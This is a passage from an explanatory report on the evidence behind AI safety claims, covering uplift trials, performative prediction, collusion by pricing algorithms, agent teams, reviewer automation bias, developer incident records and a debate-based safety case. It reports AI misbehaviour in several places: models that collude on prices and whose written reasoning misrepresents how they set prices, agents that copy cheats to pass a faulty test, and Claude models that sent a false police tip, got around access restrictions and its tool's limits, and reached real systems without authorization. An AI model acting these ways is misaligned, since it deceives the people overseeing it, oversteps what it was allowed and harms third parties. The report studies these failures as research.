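Zhang and colleagues note that participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, that a few found some of the questions online, and that the first group was very small. The lower end of the interval is still well above 1, so these weaknesses probably don't explain the whole effect.

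The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The results fit this, but the figures of 4.16 and 1.4 aren't on the same scale. The first compares the accuracy of answers, which a novice can copy from a model. The second compares the chance of completing a physical task, for which a novice still has to learn to keep cells alive.

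Both trials used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best. Neither tested trained biologists with AI. The participants were volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. A determined attacker might work for years instead of weeks, or recruit someone with the skills the novices lacked.

Newer trials are not always more informative. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Reflection describes a trial of its own model. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

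That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison, because no group worked without AI. If both models helped a great deal, the two groups could still have done equally well. The comparison is better suited to the narrower question of whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from a model people can already use. Even for that question, ten people per group is very few. If one person succeeded in one group and four in the other, that would be a fourfold difference. But if the two models were equally helpful, five successes would split at least that unevenly in the same direction about 15% of the time.

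Even a good trial would not show how much harm a given uplift would cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to estimate this. They predicted that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The predicted risk rises less than the uplift partly because an outbreak also requires an accident or somebody who wants to cause one. The forecasters' estimates of the biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, though this does not necessarily make the estimates more accurate.

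## Markets and groups of AI agents: models, trials and field data

Suppliers, customers and rival firms also adjust to a learned system, even when they mean no harm, and this changes the inputs it will receive. The bounds on average error leave this out, because they assume that payments come from the same source whichever model the bank uses.

### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its framework, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the weights θ of the model in use. One example is a lender that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

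Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest batch, but the new model then changes the data again. Suppose the bank forecasts the number of fraudulent invoices each month and assigns staff to check invoices in proportion to the forecast θ. Fraudsters would send 60 if nobody checked, and each fraud added to the forecast deters k of them, so the actual number is 60 − kθ. If the bank uses each month's count as the next forecast, then

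next θ = 60 − kθ

With k = 0.5, a first forecast of 60 leads to 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and the forecasts settle at 40. With k = 1.2, a first forecast of 30 leads to 24, 31.2, 22.6 and 32.9. The swings grow until months with 60 frauds alternate with months with none. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the balance point by k, so the forecasts settle only if k is below 1.

The general theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the weights change by one unit. The other two describe the loss: γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope changes with the weights or the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore settles on a single model if

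ε < γ/β

For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the fraud example, ε is k.

The developer chooses the loss, so γ and β hold by construction. But ε is an assumption about how fraudsters respond to being checked. Perdomo and colleagues expect the developer not to know D(θ). They tested the theorem on real credit data but assumed a formula for how applicants would alter their applications, so they set ε themselves. The bank could estimate k by varying the number of checks at random, though it can count only the frauds it discovers. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, but fraudsters may respond more strongly next year.

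In some settings no value of ε is large enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin, where schools can give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, so a tiny change in the model's weights can greatly alter a student's chance of graduating.

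Farina and Perdomo prove a result that doesn't need ε. If we pick at random among all the models that any low-regret learner has used, no single model would have had a much lower average loss on the data this mixture produces. The result holds for every possible response, because regret bounds allow an opponent to choose each loss after seeing the model. In the fraud example, the bank only has to average all past months instead of copying the last one. With k = 1.2, the forecasts are 30, 24, 27.6 and 27.4, and they settle near 27.3.

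A stable model can still be harmful. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the lender predicted 50%, and each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the true rate by 2.5 points. Retraining settles at a prediction of about 77%, which is correct partly because the prediction itself raised the default rate. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 90%, which raises the default rate to 80%. The error falls because outcomes are easier to predict when a larger majority of borrowers default.

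### Pricing algorithms in simulation

When rival firms all use learning software, each program is part of the others' environment. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated this with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate Q of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every period it updates one entry:

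new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

α sets the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on future profit, usually 0.95. In the main version, two firms choose among 15 prices, and a situation is the pair of prices they charged last time, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. The programs start by choosing prices at random and increasingly choose the best price in the table. They have no instructions to cooperate and cannot communicate.

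A 1992 theorem shows that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a fixed environment. It does not apply here because each program's rival keeps changing. There is no general proof that two such programs will converge, so Calvano and colleagues had to test this by running them. Nearly all the runs converged, after an average of 850,000 periods in a typical setting.

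Prices settled well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the programs earned between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why neither firm undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the firm that made it. When the discount factor δ was only 0.35, so that future retaliation mattered little, the profit figure fell from 85% to 16%.

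In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found high prices even among programs with no memory, which cannot retaliate. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn. Their own programs priced almost competitively without memory, so the high prices in their main version probably depend on retaliation.

A more practical objection is that learning takes too long. At one price change an hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, but they accept that the time scale is an open issue.

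### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and the stations must report every price change to the authorities. The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors.

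Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's decision to support the software should not depend on conditions at one station.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, summarize its results. They classify about 20% of stations as adopters and estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. Margins did not rise where only some had adopted, or at stations with no local competitor. Better demand forecasts should have helped those stations too, so this pattern suggests the software weakened competition.

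The estimates depend on how the researchers identify adopters. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used slightly different signs of adoption, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the overall rise in margins at 9%. The result for two-station markets where both stations adopted was similar, at 38%. In the draft, margins took about a year to start rising, which fits the idea that the software had to learn. The data don't show whether competitors bought the same program, which could coordinate their prices without learning. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that the companies broke the law.

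The most awkward finding for a regulator is that the software had no effect when only one of two stations adopted it, so testing it against human competitors would probably have missed the problem.

### Language models that set prices

Language models remove one obstacle to collusion because they are already trained. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. An agent built on a language model can start from instructions in ordinary English.

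Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in simulated markets with two and three firms and checked whether each model's written reasoning matched its behaviour. The reasoning of the model that colluded most openly included the goal of cooperating, but misrepresented how the model reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to prevent collusion.

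Real markets may be less favourable to collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms have different models, prompts and data. The effect of these differences has to be measured, and it could change whenever a firm switches models.

### What game theory can prove

Game theory proves results about groups. It assumes that we know what each player wants and that each does the best it can, given what the others do. Strategies that meet the second condition form a Nash equilibrium.

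Suppose two firms charge the monopoly price until one undercuts, after which both charge the competitive price forever. Let C be a firm's profit per period while both cooperate, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its profit under competition. Undercutting doesn't pay if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). With the demand and costs that Calvano and colleagues used, C is about 0.337, D is 0.412 and N is 0.223, so δ must be at least 0.4. This agrees with the collapse in profits they found at 0.35.

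But the theorem doesn't predict that firms will collude when δ is above 0.4, because charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium. Game theory can show which outcomes are stable, but we need observations to learn which one occurs.

Calvano and colleagues also tested the assumption that each player chooses the best response to the other's strategy. In their main setting, both programs did so in about half of the runs, and falling short of a best response reduced a program's profit by only 0.2% on average. The assumption was a good approximation for the situations the programs actually reached, but it held less well for those they seldom met.

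The premise that each player's objective is known is easier to justify for Q-learning programs than for language models. A Q-learning program maximizes whatever its developer enters as profit, so the premise holds by construction. A language model instructed to maximize profit may follow the instruction imperfectly or weigh it against other things it learned in training. The same doubt applies to proofs about the equilibrium of a debate between two models.

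Regret bounds allow weaker assumptions. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to several learners and show that if all of them have low regret, the mixture of everything they did is stable for each of them. The bank can make sure that its own algorithm has low regret, but not that its rivals' algorithms do. Even if they all had low regret, the theorem would not rule out a stable result that is bad for customers.

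### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work together can also influence one another through what they write. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input, and the instructions forbade this. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

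Agents in a team could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Only 4% cheated when the file contained only honest work, but 94% did when it contained a cheat marked "accepted". An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. A simple model of incentives would have predicted this badly, because an agent that only wanted its work accepted would have had little reason to copy a method that kept failing review. Vaid suggests that the file also showed agents how to cheat.

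Suppose 16 agents share such a file, and each independently has a 4% chance of cheating when it sees no cheat and a 94% chance when it sees one. The chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.96^16, or 48%. If the automatic check accepts that cheat, the average cheating rate in the next round is about 0.48 × 94% + 0.52 × 4%, or 47%. Even if a held-out test of one agent had measured the 4% perfectly, its bound would not cover the second round, because the inputs then include what the other agents wrote.

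The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, which supports an upper bound of about 3.5% on its cheating rate in that situation. The rates may not apply to payments, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

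A guarantee that covers every input, such as the bank's spending limit, still holds in a group of agents, because a message from another agent is also an input. But a hundred agents could each send the same fraudster a payment just under the limit. The bank therefore needs a separate limit on the total, enforced by software that tracks all the payments.

### Nobody's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test patients, which alone costs $1,445 per patient on average.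 The task therefore tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

A single agent running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught far more cases than a team of one manager and eight programmers running the same model, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two older models and 5 points or less for another two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Knowing how a model behaves alone, or in a team on a different task, would not have been enough to predict these results.

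The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents led by 24 points, but by only 4 points among runs that were alike in these three behaviours. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random and a language model labelled them. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less.

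Stronger evidence comes from changing the team. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

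A bank could split its payments agent into separate agents for reading invoices, looking up accounts and sending money, then prove that each one meets its specification. If no specification includes checking that the right supplier gets paid, the proofs don't show that it will be, which is what customers care about most.

### Sharing with other people's agents

In both of those studies, the agents in a team had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and made the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users.

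With the computing budget, a coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they couldn't. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Messages between agents didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents successfully booked 81% of urgent patients without messages and 70% with them. When agents arranged shared meals and trips, they nearly always sent a user's special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the message only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered.

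Some of these failures have simple remedies. The researchers reran orders that had gone wrong, using software that blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. With the block, a proof no longer has to assume that agents read their messages before ordering, because the software guarantees it. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

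Both remedies need someone with authority over the shared system. Rival banks may have no such person, and a common coordinator could be illegal if it affected their prices. Clark and Ershov describe a cartel of this kind, in which competitors never talk to one another but all use the same intermediary.

Agents can also fail as a group because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents choose between two services, A and B, and can complete eight jobs if at least six choose A and at least two choose B. If each agent independently picks A with probability 75%, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine make the same choice, which is A 75% of the time, the average is 5. Testing one agent can't distinguish these cases, because it picks A 75% of the time in both. In the experiment, two of the models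 split their choices between A and B in about the same proportions whether the agents in a group received the same random number or different ones, but the groups did much better with different numbers.

Testing its own agent is not enough to support the bank's claim that the agent will not worsen a panic. The bank can measure how often its agent would pull money out after bad news, but the severity of the panic also depends on how many rivals use the same model and news feed, which those tests can't show.

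## Operators: human trials and incident records

The last of the bank's seven claims is that staff stop the wrong payments that reach them. "A person checks the output" is a behavioural premise, because software can require someone to press "approve" but can't make them check the payment first. To use this premise, the bank needs a catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that reviewers stop.

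*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. People can be "in the loop", approving each decision; "on the loop", monitoring and stepping in when something looks wrong; or "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing overall results. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

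### What reviewers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest measurements of this bias, a trial by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

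| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect a catch rate. If 100 wrong payments reached the bank's staff, 20 would get through at a catch rate of 80%, and 75 would get through at the rate of the moderately experienced radiologists.

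People also miss problems that an AI fails to point out. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people checked images for faults with an AI's help. When an AI that gave no explanations missed a fault, they missed it too in 43.1% of cases.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less automation bias. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to follow incorrect advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Committing to an answer first may have helped participants resist, although the task was also very different from reading mammograms. The bank could try the same approach by having staff look up the supplier's account before they see the agent's choice.

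Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that fitted their own work.

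A randomized trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence about the catch rate. If the chatbot was seldom wrong, doctors could have accepted most of its errors without a visible effect on their notes as a whole.

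### Explanations, training and workload

In the fault-detection study, explanations reduced the number of missed faults and rarely did harm. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The difference may come from how easy an explanation is to check. The fault-detection participants could easily verify a fault once they had found it, whereas the medical review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. If so, the bank should show staff the account number on the invoice next to the one in the supplier file, rather than a fluent paragraph about why the agent chose the account, which might only make a wrong payment more convincing.

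More experienced people usually do better, as the mammogram trial found. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases and found a much larger effect, with an odds ratio for automation bias of 0.09 at the higher level of training. If half of the junior residents' decisions showed automation bias, about 8% of the senior residents' decisions would. With only 20 residents, the true effect could be far smaller. Neither the residents nor the West Point cadets were randomly assigned to their level of training, so these comparisons don't show that a training course would make the bank's staff more careful.

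The evidence on workload is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that most research links automation bias to multitasking, but that it also occurs when people have only one task. The effect of time pressure seems to depend on the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias also vary with the interface and with how accountable people are. The bank therefore can't rely on a catch rate measured in a hospital trial, or even in another department.

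### Fewer errors, less careful checks

Even a catch rate that the bank measures itself can change when the agent improves. Let e be the share of reviewed payments that are wrong, and m the share of those that reviewers miss. The share of payments that are wrong and still get through is

e × m

If the miss rate m stays the same, halving the error rate e halves the harm. But reviewers who seldom see an error may stop expecting one. Suppose 2% of payments are wrong and reviewers miss 5% of those errors, so 0.10% of all payments are wrong and get through. If a better agent halves the error rate to 1% but reviewers now miss 15% of the errors, that figure rises to 0.15%, and the harm is 50% higher.

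Halving the errors doesn't reduce the number missed if the miss rate doubles. Careful reviewers have the most room to get worse. If reviewers already miss more than half of the errors, their miss rate can't double, so halving the errors always helps at least a little.

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous. In one experiment, students got no feedback during the main task but knew what share of the images showed cancer. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

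The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Here 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancer. When 20% of the feedback images also showed cancer, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells.

If these figures applied to the bank, cutting wrong payments from 20% to 10% of all payments would cut those that get through from about 7.5% to 5.1% of all payments, a fall of a third instead of a half. This is only a rough illustration, because the two groups worked under different conditions and were looking for rare cells rather than checking an AI. Errors at the bank should be much rarer than 10%, and these experiments don't show how much worse reviewers would do at that level.

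Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. When 10% of the images showed cancer, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. The bank could instead let either of two reviewers stop a payment. If each missed 51% and their errors were independent, both would miss 26%. But when problems are rare, everyone is more inclined to decide that nothing is wrong, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

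The field experiment is also the best evidence that the catch rate needn't fall. For some participants, half of the feedback images showed cancer, while only 20% of the unlabelled images did, as before. These participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. So the miss rate depends partly on how common errors are among the cases people get feedback on, which an employer can control.

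Asking for probabilities helped too. In one set of averaged answers, about 75% of the images that the group rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. Epping and colleagues used images with known answers to correct these underestimates. With unbalanced feedback, groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells when they gave yes-or-no answers. When they gave probabilities, and both the individual and group estimates were corrected, they missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells.

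Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less careful, if the errors that remain are harder to spot. Suppose the agent makes 50 obvious errors, of which staff catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. Then 40 errors get through. An update that removes all the obvious errors halves the number the agent makes, but 35 still get through. If it removes the subtle ones instead, only five do. The bank therefore has to measure the catch rate again after each update.

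### A false tip that nobody saw

In all of these trials, somebody looked at the output because the researchers had asked them to, but outside the laboratory there may be nobody looking at it.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was running an automated test in which it made up tasks on random web pages and carried them out. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

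Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam label on the police's side kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but Anthropic could not have counted on it.

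The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, when the model couldn't complete its task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

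For the bank, a catch rate from a trial applies only to the payments that staff check. If staff read one payment log in ten and notice 80% of the errors in the logs they read, they catch 8% of all errors. They may catch even those too late, since money is much harder to recover after 72 days than on the same day.

### Configuration as a premise

The instructions in the Philadelphia case also had a gap. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but these rules allowed it to submit ordinary forms. Software that blocked all form submissions would have prevented the tip whatever the model tried to do.

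Instructions like these are part of a system's configuration, along with its tools, permissions, filters and interface. A test shows how a model behaves in one configuration, and the result may not hold in another. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every prompt injection in a constrained coding environment but not in a graphical interface. The certificates for AI judges have the same limit, since a new system prompt requires a new certificate.

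The premise that the configuration in use matches the tested one can be a premise by construction if software locks the settings and an auditor can check them, but it is a behavioural premise if operators can change the settings.

A dispute over an election test shows how hard it can be to settle which configuration a result applies to. In November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The report's figures came from a study, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, that put real voters' questions to seven AI products. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could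 mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. For Claude, one answer in three was wrong or outdated.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had separately compared Claude's responses through the developer interface and on the web and found them comparable. If that comparison was sound, missing safeguards probably don't explain much of Claude's error rate. But Anthropic's objection was reasonable in principle, because researchers who tested chatbots for an earlier election had already warned in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public websites. The most useful evidence would be a published comparison of answers to the same questions, asked on the same days through both interfaces.

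A configuration can also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* found that Google's AI search replaced its written summaries with lists of links around February 2, 2026, in the middle of the study. The change affected some topics more than others.

Developers can also misjudge their own configurations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the model to the open internet. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Even good test results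 for those classifiers would not have applied to any of these exchanges.

### Missing denominators

Incident reports show failures that trial designers might not think of, but they seldom show how common those failures are. Anthropic found three of the four security incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security test, a rate of one per 47,000. It found the fourth in a set that the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Measured against the wider search, the rate is one per 120 million.

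The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although it describes the same model behaviour and includes one more incident. The difference comes from adding transcripts in which the model mostly had no chance to cause such an incident. The bank cannot use either rate to estimate how often its agent would misuse a connection it was not supposed to have. For that estimate, Anthropic would need to count the runs in which the model had both a connection and a reason to use it, and to know what share of incidents its search can find. Its wider search used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and either step could miss incidents.

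The election study's denominator is the number of questions, not the number of voters. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) adds that, in a sample from one week, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. To estimate how many people a wrong answer misled, we would also need to know how many people asked about voting logistics and acted on the answer without checking it.

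Trials can show what caused an error more clearly than incident records can, but their conditions are less realistic. Dratsch and colleagues knew exactly how many wrong suggestions each radiologist saw, and could attribute the drop in accuracy to them. But 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers.

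The bank can combine some of the strengths of both by planting known errors among the real payments that its staff review and using software to block the planted payments from being sent. If staff catch 240 of 300 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points, and the bank can use that figure to estimate its total risk. Planting errors also makes wrong payments more common, which should keep reviewers more alert, so the 80% may not hold if the bank stops. The figure also applies only to errors like the planted ones, and fraudsters will try to write invoices that look different.

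## A safety case sketch built on learning theory

The bank can test its reviewers with planted errors because it knows what a wrong payment looks like. This doesn't work when an AI system does research that nobody at the company can easily judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might still argue that such a system will not choose to cause serious harm, even though it could. It is the first safety case sketch whose main evidence is theory about training rather than test results. Many of its details are hypothetical and depend on research that nobody has done yet.

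### A research agent in an offline datacentre

The system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results that lead the company to trust a method that doesn't work.

The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send in a question, and the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model, which can't run code, gives researchers advice and needs its own safety argument.

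Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so even a sincere mistake counts as dishonest. They make four claims: training brings the agent close to an equilibrium of a debate game, an agent at such an equilibrium is rarely wrong, retraining during use keeps it that way, and the company can tolerate the errors that remain.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, proposed debate with two colleagues in 2018. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The debaters can narrow a large dispute to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. They end up disagreeing only about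 which version of a software library the company uses, which the judge can look up.

A dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a quick test and see that the number isn't prime. But Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. To find the false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If he challenges an interval at random, he will usually challenge a true claim and lose.

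Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Bob express his uncertainty instead. In their protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the claim itself, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the difference and loses when she got it wrong.
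4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she earns almost nothing.

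An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too precisely on any subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim from its correct answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure.

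If an argument is unstable, Bob could be badly wrong about the main claim while only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice would struggle to expose him. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, which makes it less useful but doesn't lead it to reward false answers.

### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

The theorem uses an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds almost optimally, and Alice can't gain much by switching strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every Alice there is a Bob who prevents her from profiting from wrong answers, and they bound his compute by a multiple of hers.

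The multiple can be enormous because it includes the factor 1/η², where η is the extra reward Alice might still get by cheating. For ρ = 4, five levels of subclaims and a tolerance of 1%, η is 0.01/4⁶, or about 2.4 millionths, and 1/η² is about 170 billion. The theorem also shows only that a good Bob exists, not that training will find him. The method that constructs Bob in the proof needs the true answers, so a developer can't run it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, suggests that any such construction probably takes exponential time.

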